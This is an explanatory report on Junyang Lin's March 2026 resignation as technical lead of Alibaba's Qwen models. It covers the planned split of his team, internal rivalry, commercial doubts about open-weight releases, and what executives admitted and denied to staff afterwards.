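# Alibaba's management response to Junyang Lin's resignation from Qwen in March 2026

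## Who was Junyang Lin, and what was Qwen's place in Alibaba?

Junyang Lin (Lin Junyang in Chinese name order) was the technical lead of Qwen, a family of artificial intelligence models that the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company Alibaba develops. He resigned on 3 March 2026. The next day Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, took questions from Lin's colleagues. On 5 March Wu sent staff a letter accepting the resignation and setting up a task force to speed up model development.

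Alibaba disclosed little about the resignation. Most of the early details came from two Chinese news outlets, LatePost and 36Kr, which both relied heavily on unnamed people close to the company. Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen's Tech Lead* translates both outlets' reporting into English, and Cheng's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead* is an edited English version of the 36Kr article.

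### The Qwen models

The Qwen models are foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and used to build many different products. Some work only with text, others also with images, sound or computer code. Alibaba launched the first in April 2023 under the name Tongyi Qianwen, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Adds Cloud Unit Executive to Top Leadership Group* (2026). Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba core businesses reignite growth, AI strategy delivers strong results* dates the first open release to August of that year.

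Developers train such a model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns of language and knowledge from a very large amount of data. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools. According to 字母榜's *Qwen新1号位首次亮相，刘大一恒能否顶住压力？* (2026), pre-training sets the model's underlying ability and post-training determines how well it performs in actual business use. Separate groups within the Qwen team handled the two stages, and the dispute behind Lin's exit was partly about how closely such groups should work together.

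Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights. Anyone may download an open model's weights and run them on their own machines, while customers can use a closed model only through the company's paid service or app. Alibaba and most journalists call the first kind "open source". *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a survey of who uses such models, calls "open-weight" more precise because it counts any model with downloadable weights, whatever the licence and however little the developer discloses about the model. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen1.5, Qwen2 and Qwen3 but kept another model, Qwen-Max, closed, as Caixin noted.

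The open models came in many sizes, which was much of their appeal. The programmer Simon Willison described the Qwen3.5 range in *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen* (2026), a blog post published the day the news broke. He wrote that the largest open model, released on 17 February 2026, has 397 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) and takes up 807 gigabytes. The 2-billion-parameter version takes up 4.57 gigabytes, and he found it notably effective for its size. A start-up could therefore choose a model to fit its hardware and train it further for its own purpose. LatePost named the coding tool Cursor among the companies that did so, and reported that many Chinese robotics firms also built on Qwen models.

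### How widely developers used them

Nearly all coverage of Qwen cites its downloads and the number of its derivatives, the modified versions that outside developers make from a model and publish. Both measures of use are based largely on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing open models.

Download totals for Qwen in early 2026 do not agree. On 13 January, the Hangzhou government's *Alibaba's Qwen leads global open-source AI community with 700 million downloads* (2026) reported 700 million downloads, nearly 400 open models and more than 180,000 derivatives. Alibaba (2026) says downloads passed one billion on 21 January, eight days later. Lambert and Brand recorded 87.5 million downloads in all of December, so developers cannot have added 300 million in eight days, and the two figures must use different counts or different cut-off dates. Lambert and Brand's own total at the start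 of March was 942.1 million, which covers only models that produce text and excludes suspicious spikes in the older data.

Download counts differ from user counts. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, including repeated requests from automated software, but a company that copies a model once and then serves it to millions of customers may appear as a single download. Comparisons between model families are more informative than the totals. In February 2026, Lambert and Brand counted 153.6 million Qwen downloads, against 71.2 million for the next eight major developers together. Qwen's cumulative total was almost twice that of Llama, Meta's open model family, and 69% of the new derivatives published that month were built on Qwen. Small models accounted for much of the gap in downloads.

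Alibaba's figures for Qwen derivatives deserve more caution. The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* compared the company's claims in August 2026 with Hugging Face's report and found 151,448 derivatives on the site, while Alibaba claimed more than 300,000. Even Alibaba's figure of 180,000 from the previous January is higher than Hugging Face's count. Alibaba may have included models published elsewhere or counted them differently, but its figures are not counts of the derivatives on Hugging Face.

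Qwen was popular with developers, but none of its models was among the five most used on OpenRouter in the week of 16 to 22 February (Lu, 2026, *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says*). Customers use OpenRouter to send requests to many companies' models.

### Qwen inside Alibaba

Alibaba had commercial reasons to give models away. Cheng explains that companies and universities that adopted an open Qwen model sometimes later bought related services from Alibaba Cloud. Feedback from outside developers also helped the team improve the next version. The revenue from giving models away is hard to measure.

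Lin led the team that made the Qwen models, which by 2026 also supported a consumer product. Alibaba launched the Qwen app, an AI assistant, in November 2025 and reported more than 300 million monthly users for it in February 2026. On 2 March, the day before Lin resigned, the company dropped the name Tongyi Qianwen and put both the models and the app under the brand Qwen, according to Smart stuff's *Lin Junyang, the leader of Alibaba's Qianwen Big Model, has stepped down* (2026).

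That team belonged to Tongyi Lab, a research group within Alibaba Cloud. Alibaba created the lab in late 2022 by bringing together language and vision researchers from the DAMO Academy, its older research institute. Other teams in the lab worked on image and video generation (Tongyi Wanxiang) and on speech (Tongyi Bailing), and some of their work overlapped with Qwen's.

Lin reported directly to Zhou Jingren, who led Tongyi Lab and was chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud, the business that sold computing power to outside customers. Zhou had joined the cloud business in 2016 as its chief scientist. In October 2025 he entered the Alibaba Partnership, the small group of senior figures that steers the company, which Caixin read as a sign of how much importance Alibaba now placed on AI. Above Zhou was Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming), chief executive of the whole group.

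Two more executives took part in the response to the resignation. Wu Zeming was chief technology officer of the whole group, a different post from Zhou Jingren's at the cloud business. *Alibaba forms task force to boost AI development after Qwen chief's exit* (Pan and Chen, 2026) lists him, Eddie Wu and Zhou Jingren as the three coordinators of the new task force. Jiang Fang was head of personnel, a title translated as "chief people officer" or "chief talent officer".

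### Lin's career

Lin, born in 1993, earned a master's degree in linguistics at Peking University and joined the DAMO Academy in 2019. Unlike many prominent figures in Chinese AI, he had no foreign doctorate. One of his early projects, KOBE, generated personalised product descriptions for Alibaba's shopping site Taobao, according to the biography in AI Engineer's *Junyang Lin*. He also worked on M6, an early Alibaba model that combined text and images.

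字母榜 and Caixin's *In Profile* (2026) both say Lin took over Qwen in late 2022, when Alibaba formed Tongyi Lab. Cheng also gives 2022, but says Lin stepped in after Zhou Chang, the previous head of Qwen technology, left. That sequence does not work, because Zhou was still at Alibaba two years later. According to TechNode's *ByteDance recruits Alibaba's large model leader amid dispute* (2024), rumours of his exit began in July 2024, and by October he had reportedly joined ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Tech Buzz China's *ZHOU Chang (周畅)* (2026) lists him as Qwen's technical lead until 2024.

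The most likely explanation is that Lin became technical lead for the Qwen series in 2022, while Zhou Chang still headed the wider model team, and was the most senior technical figure only from 2024. This is an inference from the dates, but it fits Willison's description of Lin as key to the open releases "from 2024 onwards".

In 2025, at 32, Lin reached P10, one of the highest technical ranks at Alibaba. LatePost described him as the company's youngest P10, while 36Kr and 字母榜 call him one of the youngest. That October he announced on X that he had set up a small robotics team within Qwen, and Bloomberg's *Alibaba's Qwen Technology Lead Sets Up In-House Robot AI Team* (2025) was based on his post. He routinely used X to announce models, advertise jobs and talk to foreign developers, so people outside China came to associate Qwen with him personally.

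Former members of Alibaba's model team told 36Kr that Zhou Chang and Lin were among the leaders who had pushed for early open releases. Caixin reported insiders' view that the open-source strategy was not Lin's alone and that Zhou Jingren had defined it. Zhou Jingren stayed, so Alibaba kept the person these insiders credited with defining the strategy when Lin resigned.

### The resignation and the other departures

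On the evening of Monday 2 March, the Qwen team released four small Qwen3.5 models, with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, for devices such as phones and laptops. Elon Musk praised their "intelligence density" on X, and Lin thanked him. Lin submitted his resignation on the afternoon of 3 March, according to LatePost's sources, and 36Kr confirmed the date. At 00:11 Beijing time on Wednesday 4 March, still the afternoon of 3 March in Europe, he wrote on X: "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen."

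He gave no reason, but he posted while Tongyi Lab was planning to split up his team. Neither he nor Alibaba answered questions from Pan and Chen that day. Alibaba's shares were down 4% in afternoon trading in Hong Kong, where the market had fallen 2.8%.

For some hours it was unclear whether Lin's decision was final. According to Caixin's chronology, he had completed the resignation procedure by 3 March, but 36Kr reported on 4 March that he had not yet settled the details with Alibaba and that senior managers were still talking to him. Caixin gives 7 March as his last day.

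Yu Bowen, the head of post-training, left at the same time. Most accounts say he resigned on the same day as Lin, which they date to either 3 or 4 March, but Zhang (2026), in *Qwen AI Head Quits, Taking Alibaba's Top AI Staff Departures to Three*, says Yu resigned on 2 March. Yu had joined the DAMO Academy in 2022 straight from his doctorate. Kaixin Li, a core contributor to Qwen3.5 and to the team's vision and coding models, published a farewell message on 4 March. 36Kr reported that several younger researchers, whom it did not name, had resigned the same day.

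Hui Binyuan, who had led Qwen's coding models, moved to Meta in January 2026, and Lin took over his work. Several reports wrongly include him among the March departures, probably because he replied to the news of Lin's exit on X with "bye qwen, me too". *Qwen Core Team Resigns* (Zhang and Xing, 2026) listed him among those who had announced their departures after Lin. Pan and Chen correctly reported that Lin was the third senior member of Qwen to leave that year, after Hui and Yu.

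Tongyi Lab had been losing senior people since at least 2024. More than ten colleagues reportedly followed Zhou Chang to ByteDance that year, and Alibaba was said to have begun arbitration against him over a non-compete agreement. Smart stuff lists three more departures in 2025: Yan Zhijie, who led the speech team, in February; Bo Liefeng, who led an applied vision team, in April; and Huang Fei, the former head of language processing, in December. None of them ran the Qwen team, but by March 2026 the lab had lost the heads of several of its main research areas in little more than a year.

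Alibaba had also hired Zhou Hao, a senior researcher from Google DeepMind who had worked on Gemini. He joined early in 2026 and reported directly to Zhou Jingren. LatePost named him as Yu's successor in post-training. 36Kr's sources said on 4 March that his formal role was still under discussion, and rumours were circulating inside the company that he would take over Lin's whole team.

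## What dispute lay behind the resignation?

The rumours about Zhou Hao spread while Tongyi Lab was reorganising Lin's team. From the first day, reporters linked the resignation to the reorganisation. Later accounts also described an internal contest and an argument over how much Alibaba should spend on models it gave away.

### The plan to split the Qwen team

By early 2026 the Qwen team could do almost everything needed to make a model. It handled both stages of training for language models, coding models, and models that work with both text and images. In mid-2025 it also began building an infrastructure group, the engineers who keep the training chips and software running. Until then the team had relied mostly on PAI, an Alibaba Cloud platform that supported several teams in the lab. LatePost, in Geopolitechs' translation, compared the result to a "full-stack AI lab".

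Tongyi Lab planned to divide Lin's unit by function. According to 36Kr's report, which Cheng gives in English, pre-training, post-training, visual understanding and image generation would become separate groups. The lab would then merge these groups with its other teams, including Tongyi Wanxiang (Wan), the image and video team, and Bailing, the speech team. Everyone would remain in Tongyi Lab under Zhou Jingren, but Lin would no longer control every stage of model development. LatePost described the split as a plan but said Lin's remit had already shrunk, so the lab may have begun the change before he resigned.

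Lin had argued for the opposite over the previous year. He wanted the people responsible for pre-training, post-training and infrastructure to work more closely together, and Caixin adds that he wanted Qwen's infrastructure to be more independent of the rest of the company. There is a reasonable technical case for closer collaboration, since post-training builds on what the model learned in pre-training. A team that runs both stages can change pre-training when it finds a weakness in post-training, while separate departments have to negotiate the change. The case for separation is that one specialised group can serve several kinds of model, and the company does not pay two teams for the same work.

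Other Chinese companies took different approaches. Caixin describes separating the two stages as the market trend, and ByteDance organised its main Doubao models that way. Tencent, however, had moved towards integration the year before by putting model training and infrastructure under one manager, Yao Shunyu.

Duplication was a problem at Tongyi Lab. Qwen had developed speech models alongside Bailing's. It was also working on models that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into a robot's movements, while another team in the lab, led by Xu Zhuhong, did similar work. The overlap was clearest in image models. From 2025 Lin tried to bring together the staff working on language, images, video and code to train models more efficiently, a person familiar with the matter told 36Kr. The Qwen team proposed merging with Wan, but the proposal failed, for reasons 36Kr did not give,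 and Qwen built its own image model, Qwen-Image.

Lin and the lab's managers each had a plan for reducing overlap. Lin wanted a larger team that would handle more kinds of model from start to finish, while the managers' plan would have spread his team's work across the lab. The dispute was therefore about authority as well as training methods.

The timing made the reorganisation harder for staff to accept. LatePost observed that companies usually reorganise research teams after a clear setback, but Qwen had a strong reputation outside Alibaba and good internal morale. Several employees told 36Kr that managers had added to the tension by saying too little about the plan.

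### Zhou Hao and the internal race

Zhou Hao's arrival further complicated the dispute. He had worked at Meta for three years and at Google DeepMind for about four, where he worked on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for Gemini 3.0. A Qwen insider told 36Kr that Zhou Hao joined Quark, another Alibaba unit, in January 2026 and soon moved to Tongyi Lab. Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?*, a newsletter article from the day of the announcement, reports that Zhou Jingren personally recruited Zhou Hao and that Lin did not readily accept the new arrangement. It does not identify a source for Lin's reaction.

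Zhou Hao's reporting line mattered more than his hiring. He answered to Zhou Jingren, so if he took over post-training, Lin would lose control of it even without a formal split. Zhou Hao arrived weeks before Yu Bowen resigned, so Alibaba probably did not hire him to replace Yu, unless Yu had already said he was leaving.

He did get the job. TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief's departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026) gives his title in November as post-training chief, a narrower role than the one rumoured in March.

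Lu, writing for the business news outlet Yicai, gives a different account. A source close to the Qwen team told Lu that Lin's exit was closely tied to Alibaba's "racehorse" system, in which a company assigns several teams to the same important or uncertain project. Lin's rival was Steven Hoi, a former professor at Singapore Management University who joined Alibaba in February 2025 and moved to Tongyi Lab that September to work on multimodal interaction models. Hoi, like Lin, reported to Zhou Jingren. By this account, Hoi's results were disappointing, Lin's team delivered Qwen3.5, and Zhou Hao was likely to be the next competitor.

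Lin was winning the race, so his reason for resigning is not obvious. The insider's explanation seems to be that the competition had no end, since another manager of equal standing had just arrived. LatePost's reporting suggests that the competition was less deliberate. It attributes a horse-race system to ByteDance and traces the overlaps at Tongyi Lab to the Qwen team's own expansion. The planned mergers would also have ended some of the duplication that such races depend on. The race may therefore explain the strain between Lin and his superiors during 2025 better than it explains his decision to resign in March.

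### The commercial case for and against open models

Alibaba's argument for open models depended on its cloud business. A source close to Alibaba Cloud told Lu that the company did not expect models alone to give anyone a lasting advantage. It expected them to become infrastructure, and the money to come from selling the computing power to run them. Free models would build the worldwide influence this business needed. The argument suited the way Alibaba earned its money. Financial Times' *China’s Alibaba shifts towards revenue over open-source AI*, published in April 2026, reports that most of the company's AI-related cloud revenue came from renting out graphics processors, the chips that train and run models.

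However, someone who downloads a Qwen model does not have to rent anything from Alibaba and can run it on a competitor's cloud instead. Some of these users would otherwise have paid Alibaba for access to a closed model. LatePost reported that people inside the company had raised this concern, and CnTechPost's *Alibaba's top AI scientist resigns as Qwen team faces restructuring* summarises it as a fear that open releases would reduce direct sales.

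Model-as-a-service, which charges customers by how much they use a model, brought in only a small share of Alibaba's cloud revenue in early 2026, and competition kept margins low. But executives were worried about future sales. AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, process far more tokens (the small units of text by which providers bill) than chatbots. Caixin (2026) reported in April that Alibaba had expected to profit as token use grew across the products built on its models. Global token use in the first quarter was about ten times that of a year earlier, according to OpenRouter. However, Qwen3.5 trailed start-ups' models in programming, one of the main areas of growing demand.

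LatePost reported that some executives called Qwen3.5 a "half-finished product" after its release on the eve of the Lunar New Year, but it did not name them or explain what they thought was missing. Recode China AI was less critical. It described Qwen3.5-Plus as an ambitious model that combined several innovations, but said better open models existed.

The Financial Times gives the most direct account of pressure on Lin. Several people familiar with the matter said the open-source approach had raised concerns inside Alibaba because it had no clear path to revenue. Senior managers increasingly pressed Lin about the large resources used to train open models, particularly after MiniMax, Zhipu and Moonshot released models around the new year that beat Qwen at coding. One person familiar with Alibaba's strategy said Lin's team was "too focused on benchmark rankings and open source". Benchmarks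 are standard tests for comparing models.

The burden was considerable for a team of Qwen's size. Cheng puts its core staff at slightly more than 100, while ByteDance's equivalent team, Seed, reportedly has nearly 2,000. The Qwen team also had to keep Alibaba's closed flagship model competitive.

Two things weaken the case against Lin, however. First, MiniMax, Zhipu and Moonshot also released open models, so their success in coding was evidence that Qwen had fallen behind in an important area, but not that openness was the cause. Second, if Caixin's insiders were right about who defined the open-source strategy, managers were pressing Lin over a policy that his superior, Zhou Jingren, had set. The person who criticised Lin's team to the Financial Times also praised Zhou as capable and in control, so the criticism may reflect the view of the side that prevailed. Alibaba declined to comment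 on the article.

### The figures behind the worry

Alibaba's rivalry with ByteDance was most visible in consumer apps. During the Spring Festival holiday in February 2026, Alibaba encouraged people to try the Qwen app by subsidising purchases made through it, such as bubble tea, cinema tickets and flights. It announced a budget of 3 billion yuan (about $437 million). According to Wallstreetcn's *The first AI Spring Festival battle, who won?* (2026), Morgan Stanley estimated that the real cost exceeded 5 billion yuan, assuming that each of roughly 200 million orders used a 25-yuan voucher. ByteDance advertised its own assistant, Doubao, through the state broadcaster's New Year gala.

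Alibaba did not publish daily user figures, as Michigan Public's *China's AI chatbots are advanced and versatile — and begging for more users* (2026) noted, and two outside estimates differed widely. Morgan Stanley used data from the research firm QuestMobile, while Reuters' *ByteDance's Doubao Won China's Holiday AI Chatbot Battle with 100 Million DAU* (2026) used data from AICPB, a website that tracks Chinese chatbots.

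| Daily users, February 2026 | Qwen before the promotion | Qwen at its peak | Doubao before the promotion | Doubao at its peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuestMobile | about 17 million | 73.5 million (7 February) | about 84 million | 144.5 million (16 February) |
| AICPB | under 10 million | 30 million (16 February) | about 25 million | over 100 million (16 February) |

Doubao was well ahead on both counts. QuestMobile's figures also help to explain why observers disagreed about how far Qwen had caught up. Doubao had about five times as many daily users as Qwen before the promotions and about twice as many when each app peaked, so Recode China AI could reasonably write that Qwen had closed some of the gap. But the absolute gap grew slightly, from 67 million to 71 million users, which supports LatePost's judgement that Qwen had not narrowed it significantly.

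The new users spent little time in the app. In the week of 16 to 22 February, Qwen's users averaged three minutes a day in it, against 8.7 minutes for Doubao's. Qwen kept more of its new users after the peak than its rivals did, and AICPB still counted 22 million daily users on 21 February. Morgan Stanley cautioned that this was partly because Alibaba had extended its vouchers to 3 March, the day Lin resigned. By May, QuestMobile counted 167 million monthly users for Qwen and 382 million for Doubao, according to TechNode (2026).

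These figures are a poor measure of Lin's work, because a separate consumer business group ran the Qwen app and the February numbers depended heavily on vouchers and television. But they help explain why Alibaba's leaders wanted the model team to serve the company's products more directly.

Qwen's absence from OpenRouter's top five is better evidence of how developers viewed the models, since they choose between models there for each task. Lu names four of the five: MiniMax M2.5, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, Zhipu's GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Qwen3.5 also did not rank near the top among users of OpenClaw, a popular agent program. But the ranking covered only the week Qwen3.5 came out, so developers had little time to switch. It also leaves out everyone who ran Qwen on their own machines or bought access directly from Alibaba Cloud.

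Two research firms ranked cloud providers in China differently for the first half of 2025. IDC put Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud unit, first with 49.2% of the market and Alibaba Cloud second with 27%. Omdia put Alibaba Cloud first with 35.8% and Volcano Engine second with 14.8%.

IDC counted tokens, while Omdia measured revenue. Customers used 536.7 trillion tokens through language models on public clouds, according to Yicai (2025), so Lu's description of this as the "AI cloud market" is too broad. Omdia's market was worth 22.3 billion yuan, according to GMT8 Press (2025). A company that rents Alibaba's chips to train its own model adds to that revenue but buys no tokens from Alibaba. IDC's separate study of AI infrastructure, which iTiger's *IDC* summarises, valued that market at 19.87 billion yuan and also ranked Alibaba Cloud first. Alibaba led in renting out computing power but trailed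 in selling the use of models.

IDC's total, which works out at about 3 trillion tokens a day for the whole market, also appears to exclude most of the use of ByteDance's own apps. Caixin's *ByteDance Pulls Ahead in China’s AI Cloud Race* (2025) reports more than 30 trillion a day for Doubao models alone by late September, over 80% more than at the end of May, which implies about 16 trillion in May. ByteDance's lead in IDC's ranking therefore probably came from outside customers. That made the lead a serious challenge to Alibaba, because ByteDance had achieved it with closed models.

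Neither study can show whether open models paid for themselves. The strategy was meant to attract customers such as a start-up that runs a free Qwen model on chips rented from Alibaba. IDC's token count would probably miss that start-up, while Omdia's revenue figure would include its rent without showing that Qwen was the reason it chose Alibaba. Both the executives who doubted the strategy and those who defended it could cite a respectable market study.

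### How well the evidence supports each explanation

The reorganisation has the best support. LatePost and 36Kr each spoke to several insiders and reported the planned split. Executives also discussed an organisational change with staff on 4 March, although they called it an expansion. The link to Lin's decision is less certain, and LatePost wrote only that the restructuring "likely" had something to do with it.

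An Alibaba insider gave a gentler account of the same events to Li (2026) in *Alibaba committed to AI advancement amid leadership shake up*, published by the state-run China Daily. The insider said that Qwen had grown from a model project into a strategic initiative for the whole group, so the company adjusted Lin's responsibilities and planned to recruit more leading researchers. According to the insider, this restructuring of roles led Lin to resign. The insider agreed that Lin's job changed before he left, but did not mention any disagreement over how to organise training. The article appeared on the day of Eddie Wu's letter and matches what executives had told staff, so it is better evidence of management's position than of Lin's reasons.

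Zhou Hao's hiring and reporting line are well established, but the claim that Lin resented them comes mainly from one newsletter. The claim of an internal race comes from a single unnamed source. Recode China AI also mentions Lin's public estimate in January that China had less than a 20% chance of winning the AI race, but doubts that the remark directly caused his exit.

Commercial pressure is a better-supported explanation than the race. LatePost described doubts about open models in March, and the Financial Times reported them in April, citing several people. In August, 凤凰网's *千问前负责人另起炉灶，腾讯、高榕押注下一代智能体* (2026), drawing on a Bloomberg report, linked Lin's exit to the open-source strategy, which it said had been in question inside Alibaba at around that time. The Financial Times went further and reported that disagreements over strategy led to the departures, citing two people and a staff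 memo. 36Kr had been more careful in March, presenting the gap between the company's AI strategy and the model team's priorities as the view of some employees, which Alibaba had not confirmed.

These explanations are compatible. Alibaba's leaders wanted more commercial value from Qwen, and Tongyi Lab's plan would have given Zhou Jingren more direct control over the people who made it. Lin disagreed with the new structure and stood to lose much of his authority under it. This is the most likely account of his resignation, but one part is inferred, because none of the insiders said that the lab designed the split to make Qwen more profitable. The lab could have made the same plan to reduce duplicated work and bring in senior researchers.

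## What did executives say to staff on 4 March, and what did they admit?

Eddie Wu and other executives met the Qwen team on 4 March, about half a day after Lin announced his resignation on X. They described the disputed reorganisation as an expansion and admitted they had explained it badly. They did not fault Alibaba's strategy in any account of the meeting. Late on 5 March, the company denied it had ever judged the model team by commercial measures.

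### How the meeting became public

Details of the meeting leaked the same day, as Xu noted in *Alibaba's AI Drama* (2026). 36Kr published the fullest account. Geopolitechs translates it at length, while Cheng's English version is shorter and leaves out some of the most revealing remarks. Recode China AI's own summary includes statements missing from 36Kr's report. None of them cites a recording or a transcript, so even the direct quotations are translations of remarks as reported.

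Accounts of the meeting differ on small points. Cheng puts the start at around noon and Geopolitechs at around 13:00. 36Kr reported that Tongyi Lab convened the meeting, whereas Xu named Wu, Zhou Jingren and the group's personnel chief. Both may be right, because Wu was chief executive of both the group and its cloud division, which included the lab.

Wu, Zhou and Jiang Fang, the head of personnel, answered the questions. The audience included staff who feared the reorganisation and staff from other Tongyi Lab teams, some of which stood to gain because they were due to absorb parts of Qwen under the lab's plan.

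One of Lin's colleagues reportedly broke down in tears at the news, and others posted the line "Qwen is nothing without its people". OpenAI employees had used the same words about their own company in November 2023 (Cheng gives 2024), when they successfully pressed its board to bring back Sam Altman as chief executive. An investor told 36Kr that losing the Qwen group would set the models back by at least six months to a year. Recode China AI called the meeting "essentially damage control", and the executives had good reason to sound reassuring.

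### What the staff asked

Liu Dayiheng spoke for the Qwen team. Both English versions of 36Kr's report describe him as the team's reinforcement learning lead, but DoNews's *消息称刘大一恒将出任阿里千问大模型新负责人* (2026) cites LatePost as reporting that he ran pre-training in March and was also temporarily in charge of post-training and coding.

The two descriptions are compatible. Reinforcement learning is part of post-training, which had just lost Yu Bowen, and coding had lost Hui Binyuan and then Lin. LatePost was probably describing Liu's duties after the resignations, and 36Kr the title he had held before them. Either way, he was one of the most senior researchers left at Qwen. Osawa reports in *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team* that Alibaba made him head of the Qwen language models that September, so it did not hold his questions against him for long, if at all.

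Liu and his colleagues asked about the planned split of their team, Zhou Hao's arrival, the direction of future models and the allocation of resources. In some of the sharpest questions, employees asked why start-ups could easily buy computing power from Alibaba Cloud while the company's own researchers faced limits on computing power and hiring.

36Kr reported that the executives responded on strategic direction, but it gave few details of what they said. It covered the reorganisation in much more detail, so its account tells us more about how managers defended the new structure than about what they wanted from the models.

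### An expansion, not a cut

The executives' main message was that the changes would expand Qwen, not shrink it. They said the expansion would take more resources and that internal politics had nothing to do with the changes. "We are growing rapidly," Jiang told staff, adding that the purpose was to bring in more talent and give the team more support.

This answer was consistent with the reported plan to break up Lin's unit, because Alibaba could hire more researchers and spend more on models while putting each part of the old team under a different manager. It could partly reassure employees who feared job losses, but those who objected to separating pre-training from post-training got no concession in any of the accounts.

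Some fear of cuts would have been understandable. In 2022 the DAMO Academy, where Lin started at Alibaba, laid off around 30% of its staff and came under pressure to break even, according to Recode China AI. None of the accounts mentions anyone raising this history at the meeting.

Jiang also defended hiring outsiders. She said that expansion always involved adjustments and that new people would inevitably change how the team worked. Lin might have agreed about recruitment. LatePost reported, citing people close to him, that he often told the leaders of small teams their most important job was to recruit people better than themselves. The harder issue, still unsettled, was how much authority newcomers such as Zhou Hao would have.

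The executives repeatedly called the Qwen foundation model the top priority of the entire group. They said that competition in large models was a matter for all of Alibaba, and that the group would coordinate model development and the infrastructure that supports it.

That promise offered the team more support but probably less independence. A member of Tongyi Lab had told LatePost that before the AI boom of 2023, the Qwen team grew with relatively little notice from the rest of the company and few interruptions. A project that is the whole group's first priority gets more money, but more senior managers also take an interest in how it runs. Lin had wanted Qwen to control more of its own infrastructure, but the executives proposed to coordinate it from above.

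### Whether Lin could come back

36Kr reported no decision about Lin's future, and Xu mentioned a rumour that he might return.

Recode China AI's account is more definite. It reports that Jiang bluntly said the company would not put anyone on a pedestal or make exceptions at any cost. The newsletter concluded that Lin had little chance of returning.

Keeping Lin could have been expensive, because Alibaba faced competition for him. Several investors and large companies had already approached him, some of them hoping that he would start his own business. A ByteDance executive told 36Kr that Lin was worth at least $100 million, though that was one person's opinion.

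Recode China AI is the only source for Jiang's remark, and it paraphrases her. The remark is still plausible, because LatePost reported the same day that Alibaba believed the organisation's needs ultimately come before any individual's preferences. The remark is also consistent with 36Kr's report of continuing talks, since managers could have kept talking to Lin without offering him special terms.

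At around 14:00 Lin posted a message for his former team: "Qwen brothers, just keep working as planned. Everything's fine." Cheng describes it as a post to Lin's private network. If the meeting began at 13:00, it may still have been going on when he posted. Lin did not explain what was fine or say whether he was returning, and some colleagues could have taken the message to mean that he was. Wu accepted his resignation the next day.

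### What each executive admitted

Wu probably said "I should have known about this earlier", but the attribution is uncertain. Geopolitechs' translation of the 36Kr article opens with that sentence as a heading, just above the statement that Wu spoke candidly to employees, but does not explicitly attribute it to him. Cheng omits it.

It is also unclear whether Wu meant that he should have known about Lin's intention to leave, the dispute over the reorganisation or the team's shortage of resources. Recode China AI's account suggests the shortage, because it reports that Wu apologised for poor communication about limits on computing power, while insisting that Qwen had always been his first priority. If so, he was conceding that he had not known how short of computing power his most important research team was. If he meant the reorganisation, the admission would be more surprising, because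 it would mean that Zhou's lab had planned to break up the team without Wu knowing how strongly Lin objected.

Jiang was clearer, saying "We didn't communicate this organizational change well enough" and, a moment later, "We may not have handled this properly." Cheng's version includes only her admission about communication. In the second sentence she went a little further, conceding that managers might have made mistakes in carrying out the change as well as in explaining it. But she hedged, and she had just been talking about how new arrivals alter a team. She was most likely referring to how managers had carried out the reorganisation, and there is no sign that she questioned the decision itself.

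Zhou acknowledged that the team had tight resource limits. He attributed the difference between outside customers and internal teams to historical reasons, which he did not explain. According to Recode China AI, he also suggested that he himself had been marginalised inside Alibaba.

That last remark seems at odds with management's claim that internal politics played no part. Zhou led the laboratory that planned the split. If he felt sidelined too, he may not have fully controlled decisions about Qwen's resources. However, Recode China AI does not report who had sidelined him or over what, and he may have wanted to show sympathy with an angry audience.

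### Did Alibaba admit to mishandling a commercial shift?

The executives apologised for poor communication and, more tentatively, for how they had handled a change in the team. Although there are reports of commercial pressure on Lin, no account of the meeting supports the stronger claim that Alibaba admitted mishandling its move to a more commercial AI strategy, and that claim has no identifiable source.

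CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026) comes closest to connecting the two subjects. It reports that executives acknowledged "insufficient communication regarding the organizational restructuring". Two paragraphs later, it describes a "strategic calculation" behind the staff changes, as Alibaba tried to balance open models against revenue from paid access. This is the outlet's own analysis, which it does not attribute to any executive.

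Coverage of the next day's letter does not establish what executives admitted either. The Information introduced its article, "Alibaba Launches AI Model Task Force as Top Researcher Resigns", with the doubts that Lin's departure had raised about Alibaba's AI development. The Decoder's *Alibaba's chief AI developer quits, taking key team members with him* summarises The Information's reporting on the letter and mentions the task force, further investment and a commitment to open source, but no apology. Li's China Daily report on the letter does not mention an apology either. The Financial Times reported disagreements over strategy in April, but Alibaba declined to comment, so that report is not an admission.

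Outside observers were quicker to see a commercial motive. Xu, writing on the day of the meeting, thought that Alibaba was trying to repeat Google Cloud's success with Google's Gemini AI models. He noted that Google's cloud business had grown 48% in the previous year, helped by AI, while Alibaba Cloud had only recently begun to recover with Qwen. Recode China AI suggested that Alibaba might once have judged the team by downloads and derivative models, but now expected Qwen to support the consumer app and sales to businesses. Both explanations are plausible, but neither writer claimed that Alibaba had conceded them.

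### What Alibaba denied on 5 March

Alibaba responded to this kind of speculation late on 5 March, in comments to China Daily. It said it had never assessed the foundation model team on commercial measures such as daily active users (Li, 2026, *Alibaba steps up focus on Qwen LLM*). It said the Qwen models were meant to keep extending the limits of model intelligence and eventually reach artificial general intelligence, commonly understood as AI that can match people across a wide range of intellectual tasks.

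This official statement is firmer evidence of Alibaba's position than any remark from the leaked meeting, but it covered only how the team had been assessed in the past. It left open what Alibaba would expect of the team after the reorganisation. Senior managers can still press a team to make its work more useful to the business, even if its performance review doesn't include commercial targets such as daily users. They can question its spending, give it different priorities or change who controls it.

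The apology and the denial are therefore compatible. On 4 March, executives accepted some blame for how they had managed the reorganisation. On 5 March, the company rejected one explanation for the departures, that it had set commercial targets for the team. Apologising for poor communication was also easier for managers, because they could acknowledge the staff's anger without reversing the split.

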